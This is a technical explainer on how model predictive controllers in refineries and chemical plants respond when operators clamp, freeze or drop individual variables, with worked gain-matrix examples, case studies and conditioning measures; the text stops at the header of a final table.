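# Overriding single variables while a plant optimizer keeps running

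## How plant optimizers work and how operators override part of them

A plant optimizer is an automatic system that repeatedly chooses values for several plant inputs at once, to keep a refinery, chemical plant or similar facility within its limits and make it more profitable. Control room operators supervise it. They can switch it off, or they can leave it running and override part of it, for example by holding one flow constant or setting a new upper limit on a temperature. The optimizer still controls everything else. Even a small override can have effects beyond the overridden variable, because the optimizer's other moves depended on the one it can no longer make freely.

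Industrial plant optimizers usually use model predictive control (MPC), which people in the industry also call advanced process control (APC). MPC predicts the plant's response with a mathematical model and solves an optimization problem at every step to choose the next moves. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version in 1973, according to *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003). By the end of 1999 there were more than 4,500 applications worldwide, most of them in oil refining and petrochemicals, according to a count cited in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg and colleagues, 2011).

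### From the valve to the production plan

The example here is a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Lighter components rise as vapour and leave at the top, while heavier ones leave at the bottom. A heater at the base, called the reboiler, supplies the vapour. A condenser at the top turns vapour back into liquid, and part of that liquid, called the reflux, runs back down the column and improves the separation.

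Each flow passes through a valve. A single-loop controller, usually of the PID type (proportional, integral, derivative), compares one measurement, such as the reflux flow, with its setpoint, or target, and opens or closes one valve to close the gap. The multivariable optimizer sits above these loops and usually sends them new setpoints rather than moving the valves itself. An economic optimizer for the unit and another for the whole plant sit above that. According to Qin and Badgwell, the PID loops typically run every second, MPC every minute, the unit's economic optimizer every hour and the plant's every day. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, put the interval between MPC calculations at 30 seconds to two minutes.

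The top of this hierarchy is looser in practice than in a diagram. Almost all the MPC products in Qin and Badgwell's survey run a small economic optimization of their own at every step. The plant-wide decision also often reaches the controller through a person. Darby and colleagues note that planners typically pass their targets to the operator, unless the site has a real-time optimizer to do it. At a refinery described in the Q3 2022 issue of the trade magazine *PTQ*, the planning team runs its economic model once a week and sets a target for total feed. Operations staff then slowly change the upper limit in the controller until the plant reaches that target. Entering a new limit is therefore a normal part of running a plant, and no one can tell from the number alone whether it reflects a planner's instruction or an operator's precaution.

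### Variables, gains and degrees of freedom

Manipulated variables (MVs) are the inputs the optimizer may move. On the column, these are the setpoints for feed flow, reflux flow and heat input. Controlled variables (CVs) are the outputs it keeps at a target or within limits, such as the purity of the two products. Disturbance variables (DVs) are measured influences it takes into account but cannot move, such as cooling water temperature, which changes with the weather.

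MVs and CVs have high and low limits. The optimizer cannot violate a hard limit, but it can violate a soft one at a penalty in its calculation. Limits on MVs are usually hard, since a valve cannot open past fully open, while limits on CVs are usually soft, since a large disturbance might otherwise leave the calculation without a solution. Many CVs have no setpoint, only a permitted range. The operator of an MPC system specifies this range, and the optimizer decides where in it to run. Liu and Sharma treat this as a key difference from PID control in *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes*, a textbook chapter on plastics manufacture.

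What connects inputs to outputs is the gain matrix, a table of how much each CV finally changes, once the plant has settled, per unit change in each MV. Seborg and colleagues reproduce a published model of a column with these gains, in the model's own units:

| | Overhead composition | Pressure drop | Lower temperature | Bottoms composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | 0.100 | 0.0016 | −2.61 | 1.32 |
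| Reflux flow | −0.390 | 0.0024 | −4.35 | 1.37 |
| Heat input | 0.300 | 0.0072 | 3.90 | −1.57 |

One more unit of reflux lowers the overhead composition by 0.390 and raises the bottoms composition by 1.37. The signs make sense if both compositions measure impurities, because extra reflux purifies the top product and carries more light material into the bottom one. Every input affects every output, which makes a column awkward to run with separate loops. If an operator raises the reflux to correct the top product, the bottom product becomes less pure, and adding heat to correct the bottom reverses some of the improvement at the top.

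Suppose both compositions must stay exactly where they are. The number of degrees of freedom is the number of MVs still free to move minus the number of CVs that must be held at a target or an active limit. Here it is three minus two, or one. The gains show that feed can rise without changing either composition if each extra unit is accompanied by about 2.7 units of reflux and 3.2 units of heat. If the plant earns money on throughput, the optimizer will raise all three in those proportions. Each unit of feed added this way also raises the pressure drop across the column by about 0.03. A high pressure drop is the standard warning of flooding, when liquid no longer drains down the column properly. Once the pressure drop reaches its high limit, it becomes a third CV to hold. No degrees of freedom remain, and the column is taking as much feed as it can with both products in specification. Economic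 optima tend to lie at points like this, where several limits meet.

When the count is below zero, the optimizer cannot hold every CV at its target. According to Jimoh's doctoral thesis, *A Vision for MPC Performance Maintenance* (2013), it can either hold only as many CVs as it has MVs or let all of them miss their targets somewhat. The weights and priorities that engineers assigned to the CVs determine which ones stay closer to their targets.

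Some plant optimizers, such as learned policies, have no such table. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), that maps plant measurements directly to actions. Unless its designers included the current limits in its input, it cannot respond to a limit that an operator changes mid-shift. MPC does let operators intervene, and they use five methods to do so.

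### Five kinds of partial override

The simplest override is to narrow a limit. The operator types a new high or low value for an MV or a CV, and the optimizer receives only that number, without a reason or an expiry time. An MV with narrower limits still counts as available but has less room to move. Operators can narrow the limits until they nearly touch, which engineers call clamping or pinching. The MV then hardly moves, although the optimizer still lists it as a free input. If an operator narrows a CV's limits until they meet, the range becomes a setpoint, and holding it uses a degree of freedom that a wide range did not.

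Freezing an MV takes it out of the optimizer's use, so it stays where the operator puts it. Qin and Badgwell describe a routine in which the software determines at each step which MVs it can use and which CVs it should control, and a frozen MV is excluded from the usable MVs. The optimizer can still include the frozen MV in its predictions by treating it as a DV, as long as its value is still measured. If the operator later moves the frozen reflux by hand, the optimizer can then respond to the change in purity before it shows up in the product. On the column, freezing the reflux leaves two MVs to control two compositions, so both products stay in specification but the feed can no longer rise.

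Dropping a CV has the opposite effect and gives the optimizer more freedom. Without the bottoms composition, the column has three MVs and only one purity to hold, and the optimizer may use the extra freedom to raise the feed rate even if this worsens the purity of the bottoms product, which it no longer controls. The operator has in effect taken over responsibility for that product. A sensor failure can also cause a CV to be dropped without anyone deciding to drop it. Two of the commercial controllers in Qin and Badgwell's survey keep running when the measurement of a noncritical CV fails, using the model's prediction in its place, and one of them drops the CV after a set time. If a critical CV fails, both controllers turn themselves off immediately.

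Adding a constraint can require more than narrowing existing limits, because the optimizer needs a model of the constrained variable. If the model already covers the variable, entering a limit is enough. If it does not, the optimizer has no gains relating its moves to that variable, and someone has to measure them. Darby and colleagues report that plant tests and model fitting often take more than half the time of an MPC project. A plant has many more outputs than the model matrix includes, so an operator on a night shift who is worried about an output that was left out can only approximate the constraint by tightening limits on the MVs that seem to drive it. A new limit can also conflict with the existing ones. Seborg and colleagues point out that badly chosen limits can leave no permitted region, in which case the calculation has no solution unless some of the limits are soft.

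In the fifth kind, the operator works one layer down, switching a PID loop to manual and setting the valve directly, so the optimizer's setpoint for that loop has no effect. Each MV therefore has a status signal from its loop. If the loop is in manual, the plant has lost one degree of freedom and the optimizer treats the MV as a DV, much as it does when the MV is frozen. If the loop is not in manual but the valve is fully open or fully closed, the optimizer may still move the MV, but only in the direction that takes the valve off its limit. A loop in manual affects the plant differently from a frozen MV, because a frozen reflux flow still has its PID loop to keep it steady, whereas in manual only the valve opening is fixed and the flow varies as pressures change.

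### Why operators take over a part

Many operators switch off the whole controller instead of overriding part of it. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, finds in *Switching off* that operators do not always isolate a problem and keep the rest running, and that this affects large controllers most. When a single large controller is off, it controls none of its CVs. A partial override keeps most of the benefit if the operator can tell which part is causing the problem.

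Sometimes the controller lacks a constraint, either because the designers left it out or because it did not matter when they built the controller but does now. The model can also be wrong. Boder gives the example of a unit running at a different feed rate from the one at which engineers tested it, so its responses no longer match the matrix. An operator who sees the optimizer overshoot every time it adjusts one input has good reason to remove that input from the optimizer's control.

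Valves are another cause. Darby and colleagues explain that when a valve is nearly fully open or closed, its loop loses control of its own measurement, and the model becomes inaccurate for every CV that depends on that loop. A sticking valve can also make the loop cycle. Operators usually respond by putting the loop in manual, and some loops stay there. *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), advises engineers looking for faulty loops to begin with those always in manual, since operators quickly lose patience with a controller that works badly.

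Operators usually tighten limits temporarily to steady one part of the process while a disturbance passes, according to Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), who studied a controller with 47 variables on a refinery column in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*. The changes can be tiny, such as lowering a high limit from 369 to 368. Operators also tighten limits to keep a margin. Richard McCormick, a systems integrator quoted in *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), describes the "safety cushion" that operators keep between the plant and its real constraints. MPC increases profit by removing that cushion, and an operator who narrows a limit restores some of it. McCormick also says that MPC is not meant for abnormal situations, so some of this caution seems reasonable.

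Operators may also override a variable because nobody in the control room understands why the optimizer moved it. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, gives an example from a paper machine, where the steam pressures in two dryer sections control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its high limit. Two separate loops would return the first moisture to its setpoint and leave the second one off. MPC lets the first moisture drop below its setpoint because that brings the second closer to its own. To an operator used to single loops, this looks like an overreaction, and the natural response is to clamp the first steam pressure, which undoes a correct compromise. Forbes and colleagues add that partial overrides also cause such surprises, because a large controller that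 has lost a few variables optimizes again with the rest and may move inputs that nobody was watching.

Training helps with this last problem but does little for the others. Boder has met operators who came back from a long break to find a controller they had never seen, and thinks it reasonable of them to switch it off. A few operators prefer to run the unit themselves. An engineer who sees only the limits cannot easily distinguish these cases, because a clamp on the reflux looks the same whether the operator has noticed a bad model or misread a good move by the controller.

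### The catalytic cracker with no freedom left

Boder's best example concerns a fluidised catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products over a hot powdered catalyst. Several controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator that burns the catalyst clean, and a train of distillation columns, all under one optimizer. When the refinery called Boder in, the optimizer had been off for quite a while. The cause was the limits the operators had set, not the software. Over time they had clamped most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and had tightened many of the CV limits, including those on product analyses, safety limits and the pressure drops that warn of flooding. Nearly every basic controller was up against a constraint, so the optimizer had no degrees of freedom left to work with.

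The three-input column shows how a plant can lose the optimizer's economic benefit without anyone noticing. If operators clamp the feed, the other two MVs can still hold both compositions. The products stay good, so nobody complains, but the optimizer has no free input left with which to improve the economics. Control fails only if they also clamp a second input, such as the reflux, because one input cannot hold two purities. A controller with dozens of variables can take many clamps, each sensible when it was made, before anything visibly goes wrong. By then, the operators have good reason to think that the optimizer does not work.

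Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in petrochemicals as well as refining. He is a consultant reporting his own experience without a count, and consultants mostly see plants that are already in difficulty. However, Darby and colleagues independently support the mechanism, saying that operators typically pinch MVs when a controller performs badly or when they do not understand it. Vargan and colleagues found a much milder case at a refinery. In one hour that they analysed closely, seven limits constrained the optimum, and three of those were tighter than their design values. Some tightening of this kind is probably normal, and a cracker with no freedom at all is likely an extreme case.

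### Which limits operators should be allowed to change

Boder describes two schools of thought on how to prevent this. Most plants give operators as much freedom as possible, letting them change limits on MVs and CVs and drop and restore any variable that is not critical. The case for this is that operators learn of a sticking valve or a missing constraint hours or weeks before an engineer can correct the model, and that good operators who think actively about constraints find better ways to run the unit.

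A few sites lock some of the limits to prevent operators from tightening them until the optimizer is useless. Operators can still turn the controller on or off and change the limits they need for operation. Supporters also argue that an operator who is unhappy with the controller then has to switch it off, which forces engineers to deal properly with a problem they could have ignored if the operator had quietly tightened the limits.

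That second argument is weaker than it sounds. The optimizer on Boder's own cracker was visibly off, yet it stayed off for a long time before anyone found out why. Locking also leaves an operator with one bad valve no middle course. The operator must either accept the optimizer's moves or switch it off for the whole unit, unless engineers have split the controller into smaller ones that operators can switch off separately, as Forbes and colleagues suggest. Boder says the choice depends on the site and its operators, and offers no figures for either policy. On the arguments alone, the open policy looks like the better default, with locks on the few limits where a clamp would cost the most. However, it lets each shift set its own limits, and a practitioner interviewed in Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* series insists that limits should be the same on every shift.

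## How a predictive controller redistributes moves when one variable is fixed

An MPC controller solves its whole problem again at every step, so it accounts for an operator's partial override within a minute or two, without any special procedure. The override makes one variable constant or moves one limit, and the controller computes new values for everything it can still move.

Early predictive controllers handled the loss of a variable badly. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers in the 1980s found that inputs and outputs could drop out of the control problem without warning when an instrument failed, a valve saturated or an operator intervened, and could return at any step. The software had no clear way to recover when the calculation had no solution. Making every limit soft did not fully solve this, because the controller then violated all of them slightly, including the most important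 ones. Later controllers ranked their limits by importance and determined at each step which variables were still available.

### One control cycle

The controller starts each cycle by reading a value and a status for every MV, CV and DV. The status shows whether the sensor works and, for an MV, whether the PID loop beneath it will accept a new setpoint.

Next the controller corrects its predictions by comparing each CV's measurement with the value the model predicted for that moment and adding the difference to all later predictions. If the model predicted 150 degrees and the sensor reads 148, every future prediction for that temperature drops by 2. Most products in Qin and Badgwell's survey work this way, which assumes that the cause of the error will stay constant. This assumption makes them slow to reject disturbances that enter through the plant's inputs. A valve in manual can cause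 such a disturbance because the flow through it drifts with pressure. If nobody measures the flow, the controller can react only after the CVs have moved. Slow analysers delay the reaction further, because the controller skips the correction until a new result arrives. If the result takes too long, the controller stops controlling that CV.

The controller then determines which CVs to control and which MVs it can move. It controls a CV if the measurement is good and the operator has enabled it. It treats frozen MVs and those with a loop in manual as DVs. If an MV's loop is saturated, a temporary hard limit keeps the MV from moving the wrong way. Qin and Badgwell call a plant with more MVs than CVs "fat", one with equal numbers "square" and one with fewer MVs than CVs "thin". Fat plants are the most common, but an operator can make a fat plant thin between two cycles by freezing enough MVs.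 Some controllers also check whether the remaining MVs now have such similar effects that controlling the CVs separately would require very large moves.

The controller then runs a steady-state calculation, which Darby and colleagues call target selection. This calculation uses the gains, limits and economics to find the values at which the plant should settle, without considering how long the plant takes to reach them. Most of the redistribution happens in this step. A clamp sets an MV's upper and lower hard limits to nearly the same value, and the calculation then has to find the best steady-state values for all the other MVs within that restriction.

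Finally, the controller plans a series of moves towards those resting values. The plan balances the CVs' distance from their desired paths, any violation of limits, the MVs' distance from their targets, and the size of the moves. The controller sends only the first move to the plant and starts again at the next cycle.

Products differ in how they treat a limit on a manipulated variable (MV) when planning moves. When Aspen Technology's DMC-plus predicts that an MV will pass its limit, it sets that MV at the limit and recalculates the others so they can compensate. Adersa's PFC plans without limits, then cuts back any move that goes too far and leaves the other moves unchanged. Qin and Badgwell say both shortcuts typically give acceptable results, although the loss of performance is hard to predict.

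Their survey uses vendor data collected from 1999 onward, and some of the vendors had merged before it was published, but newer documentation supports its general outline. In Siemens' *Equipment Modules for PCS 7 using the example of the Chemical Industry* (2023), a guide to ready-made control modules, each MV of the standard predictive controller has a logic block that forces its value when hardware fails or the link to the PID loop below breaks. A variant of the module that controls only one CV has spare MV channels, and engineers connect extra measured disturbances to the tracking inputs of those channels. This makes sense only if the controller treats a tracked MV as a measured disturbance, as the survey describes.

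Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) describes a larger controller, whose settings include the importance of each CV and target values for the MVs. Honeywell's RMPCT was in the 2003 survey, and the refinery that Vargan and colleagues studied two decades later runs the same product line. The cycle seems to have lasted, but finer details, such as which product cuts moves back, describe the market around 1999 and may no longer hold.

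### The compensation rule

A small plant with round numbers shows what the steady-state calculation does after a freeze. It has three MVs, u1, u2 and u3, and two CVs, y1 and y2, with these gains:

| | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| y2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

All values are changes from the current operating point, and both controlled variables, y1 and y2, start at their targets. The operator lowers u1 by 1 and freezes it there. If nothing else moved, y1 and y2 would each fall by 1. To prevent this, the controller has to raise both by 1 using only u2 and u3.

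For a plant of any size, split the gain matrix into the columns of the frozen MVs, G_f, and the columns of the remaining ones, G_r. The frozen MVs change the CVs by G_f Δu_f, and the others change them by G_r Δu_r. The CVs stay where they are if the two effects cancel:

G_r Δu_r = −G_f Δu_f

In the small plant, this gives two equations:

0.9 Δu2 + 1.0 Δu3 = 1

1.0 Δu2 − 1.0 Δu3 = 1

Adding them gives 1.9 Δu2 = 2, so u2 rises by about 1.05 and u3 by about 0.05, and neither CV moves. Nearly all the compensation comes from u2 because it affects both CVs in almost the same way as u1. If an operator lowered u1 to relieve some equipment that u2 also loads, the rise in u2 would restore most of the load.

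After one manipulated variable (MV) is fixed, the controller must use the remaining MVs to keep the controlled variables (CVs) at their targets. If as many MVs remain as there are CVs, normally exactly one set of moves does this. If more remain, many sets do, and the controller picks the one that minimizes its objective function. If fewer remain, usually none does, and at least one CV must miss its target.

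Before the override, the small plant had one degree of freedom. The only way to move the inputs without changing either CV was to lower u1 by 1, raise u2 by 1.05 and raise u3 by 0.05, or to make some multiple of that move, including the reverse. The controller used this freedom to save money. Suppose a unit of u1 or u3 costs 10 and a unit of u2 costs 12. The controller would have kept u2 at its lower limit and used u1 to make up the difference. When the operator lowers u1 by 1, the controller has to raise u2 and u3 to hold the CVs. This saves 10 on u1 but adds 12.6 on u2 and 0.5 on u3, so the override costs about 3 for as long as it lasts. The operator may not realize that fixing u1 leaves the controller no freedom to reduce this cost.

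A clamp gives the same resting values as a freeze. If the operator sets both limits on u1 to 1 below its current value, the controller has to lower u1 itself, and the same two equations apply. The equations describe only where the plant settles, though, and the timing differs. Suppose u1 affects y1 within 5 minutes and u2 takes 20. If the operator moves u1 by hand, y1 will dip before u2 can compensate, however good the model is. The controller can instead lower u1 gradually while raising u2. Unless the change is urgent, moving a limit in small steps is therefore probably gentler than freezing the variable and moving it by hand.

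The rule also relies on the model's gains, including that of the frozen variable. Suppose the true gain from u1 to y1 is 1.2, not the model's 1.0. After the compensation, y1 settles 0.2 too low. The correction step detects this error, and the controller raises u2 and u3 by another 0.1 each, which brings y1 back without disturbing y2. An error in the frozen MV's gain therefore causes only a temporary deviation. Errors in the remaining MVs' gains matter more, because the controller also uses those gains to make the correction.

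### Ranges and active limits

For a CV with a range and no target, the controller needs to compensate only enough to keep it within the range. Suppose y1 must stay at its target but y2 may fall by up to 1, and the operator again lowers u1 by 1. The cheapest way to restore y1 would be to raise u3 by 1 and leave the expensive u2 alone. But u3 lowers y2, which u1 has already lowered, so y2 would end up 2 below its starting point and outside its range. The controller instead raises u2 and u3 by 0.53 each, which holds y1 at its target and leaves y2 exactly 1 lower. The override now costs about 1.6, half as much as when both CVs had targets.

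The override changes which limits are active. Before it, u2 was at its low limit and y2 was within its range. Now u2 is off its limit, and the operator sees y2 at a limit although nobody touched it. The next disturbance could push y2 outside its range.

An operator can also tighten a limit without any visible effect. At the refinery Vargan and colleagues studied, the controller had 10 MVs and 19 CVs, each with a high and a low limit, so there were 58 limits in all. In the hour they examined most closely, only eight were active, including one the plant had already violated. A small change to any of the other fifty would have had no effect at that moment, but it might matter hours later, possibly on another shift, when the plant reached the new limit.

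To calculate the loss from operators' changes to the controller's limits, researchers built a steady-state copy of its optimization. For each active limit that an operator had changed, they solved the problem with the operator's value and again with the documented one, and took the difference in cost as the loss. They compared this with a quicker estimate from Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the optimal cost changes per unit change in a limit. Both methods ranked the limits in the same order throughout the 48 hours of data.

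The three limits that operators had tightened in the sample hour were all high limits on CVs:

| | Documented limit | Operator's limit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV 20 | 369 | 368 | 9,999 |
| CV 8 | 326 | 316 | 9,999 |
| CV 1 | 195 | 191.5 | 93 |

Multiplying the cost per unit by the size of the change gives about 10,000 for CV 20, 100,000 for CV 8 and 330 for CV 1. CV 8 accounts for about 90% of the total, so an engineer who can ask the operators about only one change should ask about that one. These amounts are in the units of the cost function, not money. Two unrelated variables have a cost of exactly 9,999 per unit, which suggests that the figure comes from the penalty weights in the calculation rather than the refinery's economics.

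The operators restored CV 20's limit after 12 hours, as they should with a temporary change. Vargan and colleagues recommend looking more closely at the other two. They also conclude that careful tightening by operators usually leaves mostly the same limits active in the optimal solution. That is plausible for changes this small, but the evidence covers only two days at one column. The conclusion does not apply to a freeze, which removes an MV's whole range at once.

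### When too few variables are left

Return to the small plant with targets for both CVs, and suppose that u2 can rise by only 0.5 before it reaches its high limit. The operator lowers u1 by 1 as before. The controller raises u2 by 0.5, and then only u3 is left to hold two CVs. Any move in u3 raises one CV and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two shortfalls always add up to 1.05. The controller can only choose how to divide them:

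| What the engineers specified | Move in u3 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 has priority | +0.55 | 0 | −1.05 |
| y2 has priority | −0.50 | −1.05 | 0 |
| Equal weights on squared errors | +0.025 | −0.525 | −0.525 |

The direction u3 moves depends on a setting that someone probably chose when the controller was new. An operator who does not know that setting cannot predict the move from the gain matrix alone.

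Commercial products offer both approaches. In Qin and Badgwell's description, DMC-plus ranks the CVs and optimizes the most important ones first. It then holds those results fixed while it optimizes the next group, so it never sacrifices a CV to improve a less important one. CVs with the same rank can share the error.

The type of optimization also affects how the error is divided among CVs. In *Linking Control Strategy Design and Model Predictive Control*, which is based on experience at Eastman Chemical, Downs explains that a linear program always settles at a corner of the permitted region. CVs then leave their setpoints one at a time as more limits become active. A quadratic program can let two CVs both miss by a moderate amount. In the small plant, a linear penalty with equal weights would make every value of u3 between −0.50 and +0.55 equally good, since the total shortfall is the same.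 A tiny change in the weights would then shift the whole error from one CV to the other. Qin and Badgwell report a related problem with linear programs, whose targets can jump around when noise or model error keeps shifting the limits.

The paper machine described by Forbes and colleagues has the same shortage of inputs. Once the second steam pressure reaches its high limit, one input has to control moisture both at the size press, partway along the machine, and at the reel, where the finished paper is wound up. The predictive controller compromises by over-drying the paper at the size press, whereas two separate loops would behave like a controller that gives the size press absolute priority. The compromise is better if the customer cares mainly about moisture at the reel, but the separate loops are better if the size press works badly with paper that is too dry. Because the steam pressure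 was at its high limit, the controller could still have lowered it. If an operator had frozen it, the controller could not have moved it in either direction, and the same compromise would also arise after disturbances that called for less steam.

With hard limits, there may be no solution. Suppose y1 and y2 each have a hard low limit 0.5 below their current value. The shortfalls must add up to 1.05, but the limits allow a total of only 1.0. If the limits are soft, the controller continues with a violation of 0.05. All the products in the 2003 survey treated MV limits as hard in the steady-state calculation, which is safe as long as someone has entered sensible limits. Only some had soft CV limits in that calculation, and Qin and Badgwell warn that the others could fail to find a steady-state solution unless engineers took further precautions. At the refinery Vargan and colleagues describe,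 the CVs have no hard high limits, which makes it easier to find a solution.

Tank levels are harder to handle. A temperature that the controller cannot hold will usually settle somewhere off its target, but a level keeps rising or falling as long as inflow and outflow differ. Downs gives the example of a reactor followed by four crystallizers in series, where the controller has five flows to control four levels and the total throughput. In the original arrangement, the feed to the reactor sets the throughput and each crystallizer's outflow controls its level. If the valve into the fourth crystallizer is fully open, that valve determines the throughput, and inflow rather than outflow has to control the level in each earlier crystallizer, all the way back to the reactor feed. The controller makes this reversal without instruction from an operator.

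Freezing the same flow would have the same effect. If the operator also freezes another flow in the line at a different rate, the crystallizers between the two must fill or drain, and the controller cannot stop it. Downs notes that plants need procedures for when more than one MV is constrained or in manual. Some controllers turn off automatically. DMC-plus gave a warning and turned off if it could not find a steady state for a level, and Darby and colleagues describe this kind of logic as common. An operator who overrides one more valve may therefore lose the predictive controller for the whole unit, leaving only the PID loops beneath it running.

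### A new control strategy after each override

A control strategy determines which inputs control which outputs. Engineers used to choose one strategy and test it against the disturbances they expected. MPC changes the strategy while the plant is running, as the reversal in the crystallizers shows. Downs considers this ability the most important feature of MPC, which he calls a "control strategy change agent". At Eastman, it was usually worth more than precise control of fast dynamics.

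Simpler control systems could also change strategy, but only in ways that engineers had laid out. Downs describes a distillation column in which two controllers each calculate a steam flow, one to keep the bottom product on specification and the other to keep the pressure drop below the point of flooding. A selector passes on the lower value, so the steam normally controls the product but controls the pressure drop near flooding. With one input, engineers could examine every case, and they simplified any scheme that became too complicated to follow. In MPC, adding another limit is so easy that engineers are not forced to simplify.

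In the small plant, suppose u3 is fixed and the controller uses u1 to hold y2. If u2 rises by 1, the controller must lower u1 by 1 to keep y2 steady, and y1 changes by 0.9 − 1.0, or −0.1. Now suppose the operator freezes u1 and releases u3. When u2 rises by 1, the controller raises u3 by 1 to hold y2, and y1 changes by 0.9 + 1.0, or 1.9. The same move in u2 now has the opposite effect on y1 and is 19 times as strong, even though the equipment has not changed. An operator who has learned from experience how y1 responds to u2 would badly mispredict that response after the override.

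Engineers face the same difficulty when they build the model. They measure each gain in a plant test, typically by moving one MV while the others stay fixed. In the small plant, such a test would give 0.9 for the effect of u2 on y1, but it would not directly measure either −0.1 or 1.9. Downs gives the example of a column where most of the control of the bottom product shifts to the reflux once the pressure drop reaches its limit. The relevant effect is then that of the reflux on the product at constant pressure drop, but the test measured it at constant heat. With the gains in that example, the effect is 1.2 instead of 1.0, a modest difference that adds to any error in the measured gains.

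A priority that looks harmless can also produce a difficult strategy. In another version of Downs's column, the controller has two MVs, heat input and feed rate. It normally uses the heat to control the composition of the bottom product and keeps the feed at its setpoint. When the pressure drop reaches its limit, the controller has to use the heat to control the pressure drop instead. If the feed rate has priority over composition, the controller lets the composition drift and everything else works well. If composition has priority, the controller must hold it by changing the feed. To do this, it relies on the modelled effect of feed on composition, which it previously used only to adjust the heat when the feed changed. An error in that part of the model would have gone almost unnoticed for years, but would now affect product quality. An operator who froze the heat input would put the controller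 in much the same position.

Downs calls such hidden strategies "time bombs" and says they tend to go off late at night or on holiday weekends. Engineers at Eastman often spent considerable time investigating a bad outcome and then found that the controller had done exactly what they had programmed it to do. Downs reports one company's experience and does not count the incidents, and the gains in the examples are illustrative. But the argument does not depend on the exact numbers, because any controller that reassigns its inputs will sometimes use parts of its model that it had hardly used before.

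Testing every case in advance is not realistic. A controller with 10 MVs has 1,024 possible combinations of available and frozen MVs, before counting the CVs and their limits. Darby and colleagues say that commissioning typically takes two to three weeks, which limits how many situations engineers can observe, and that some combinations of limits appear only in certain seasons. For each MV that operators often freeze, engineers can at least calculate which other MVs will move at steady state and by how much, and check for unexpected moves. With the compensation rule, this takes little computation.

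Another option is to use smaller controllers, as Forbes and colleagues suggest. When a large controller loses some of its variables, its unexpected moves may be correct, or they may be an undesirable result of running the plant in an unusual way. A smaller controller is easier to anticipate and has fewer MVs to watch, but compensation is weaker. If u1 and u2 belonged to separate controllers that did not communicate, freezing u1 would not immediately move u2, but y1 and y2 would then fall until something else corrected them. Smaller controllers may still be the better choice for a unit where operators override variables often, provided the split runs between parts of the plant that affect each other little.

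Smaller controllers do not remove every bad combination, because two MVs are enough to produce one. If the limit on Downs's column is the flow of top product rather than the pressure drop, and the feed rate has priority, the controller can reduce that flow only through the heat input. The gain from heat input to top product flow is 0.01, so reducing the flow by half a unit requires changing the heat input by 50 units.

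## Why the remaining moves can become large and erratic

Two MVs can each have a strong effect on a plant and still be a poor pair to control it with. In the small plant with three MVs and two CVs, u1 and u2 both have gains of about 1 on each CV. If the operator freezes u3, these two have to do all the work:

Δy1 = 1.0 Δu1 + 0.9 Δu2

Δy2 = 1.0 Δu1 + 1.0 Δu2

Suppose the controller now has to raise y1 by 1 and hold y2. To hold y2, it must match any rise in u1 with an equal fall in u2, and moving each by 1 in this way raises y1 by only 0.1. It therefore has to raise u1 by 10 and lower u2 by 10. With all three MVs free, the smallest moves that have the same effect are +0.28 in u1, +0.24 in u2 and +0.51 in u3. Freezing u3 makes the other two move roughly 40 times as far.

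Moves that large often hit limits. If u1 can rise by only 3 and y2 has priority, the controller raises u1 by 3, lowers u2 by 3 and gains 0.3 in y1. This uses all of u1's remaining range and achieves less than a third of the intended change in y1.

### Strong and weak directions

The two remaining MVs have a strong effect when they move together. Raising both by 1 raises y1 by 1.9 and y2 by 2. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes y1 by only 0.1 and leaves y2 unchanged. These two combined moves are the strong and weak directions of the gain matrix. A matrix with one direction much weaker than another is ill-conditioned.

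Qin and Badgwell stress that this is a feature of the process, so any control algorithm has to deal with it. Their example is controlling the temperatures of two neighbouring trays in a distillation column independently. Aspen Technology's patent *Online control calculation for models containing near colinearity and uncertainty* gives an example with reflux and reboiler steam in a high-purity column. Moving them half a unit in opposite directions makes one product a unit purer and the other a unit less pure. Making both products a unit purer requires raising reflux and steam by about 200 units each.

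Weak directions also explain why the large moves come and go. If a disturbance lowers both y1 and y2 by 1, the controller only has to raise u1 by 1. If a disturbance lowers y1 by 1 and raises y2 by 1, the controller has to raise u1 by 19 and lower u2 by 20. An operator could freeze u3, watch the controller run smoothly for a week, and then see it make large moves for no apparent reason.

The operator can cause such a disturbance by moving the frozen variable, u3, because it raises one CV and lowers the other. If the operator lowers u3 by 0.1, the controller must raise u1 by 1.9 and lower u2 by 2.0 to hold the CVs. When u1 was frozen, lowering it by a full unit required moves of only 1.05 and 0.05.

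### Condition number and relative gain

The usual measures of directionality start from singular values. Take the size of a set of moves as the square root of the sum of their squares, and measure the size of the response in the same way. The largest singular value, σ_max, is the greatest response per unit of movement, and the smallest, σ_min, is the least. (If the plant has spare MVs, σ_min leaves aside the combinations that change no CV at all.) The condition number is their ratio:

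γ = σ_max / σ_min

With all three MVs free, the singular values of the small plant are 1.95 and 1.41, so the condition number is 1.4. Freezing u3 leaves the larger value at 1.95 but reduces the smaller one to 0.051, so the plant has almost no gain in its weak direction and the condition number rises to 38.

The relative gain, which Bristol introduced in 1966, compares two gains between the same MV and CV. The first is the gain when the other MVs stay still, and the second is the gain when the other MVs move to hold the other CVs constant. For two MVs and two CVs, with g12 standing for the gain from the second MV to the first CV and so on, the ratio is:

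λ = 1 / (1 − g12 g21 / (g11 g22))

With u3 frozen, u1 raises y1 by 1.0 per unit if u2 stays still, but by only 0.1 if u2 moves to hold y2. The ratio of these two gains, called the relative gain, is 10. The relative gain array (RGA) lists this ratio for every pairing of an MV with a CV, and here its entries are 10 and −9. A value near 1 means the other variables hardly interfere. As the two MVs become more alike in their effects, the value grows without limit. When the effects are exactly proportional, the pair is collinear, and no moves can control the two CVs separately.

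| Frozen MV | MVs left | Condition number | Relative gain of the first MV left on y1 |
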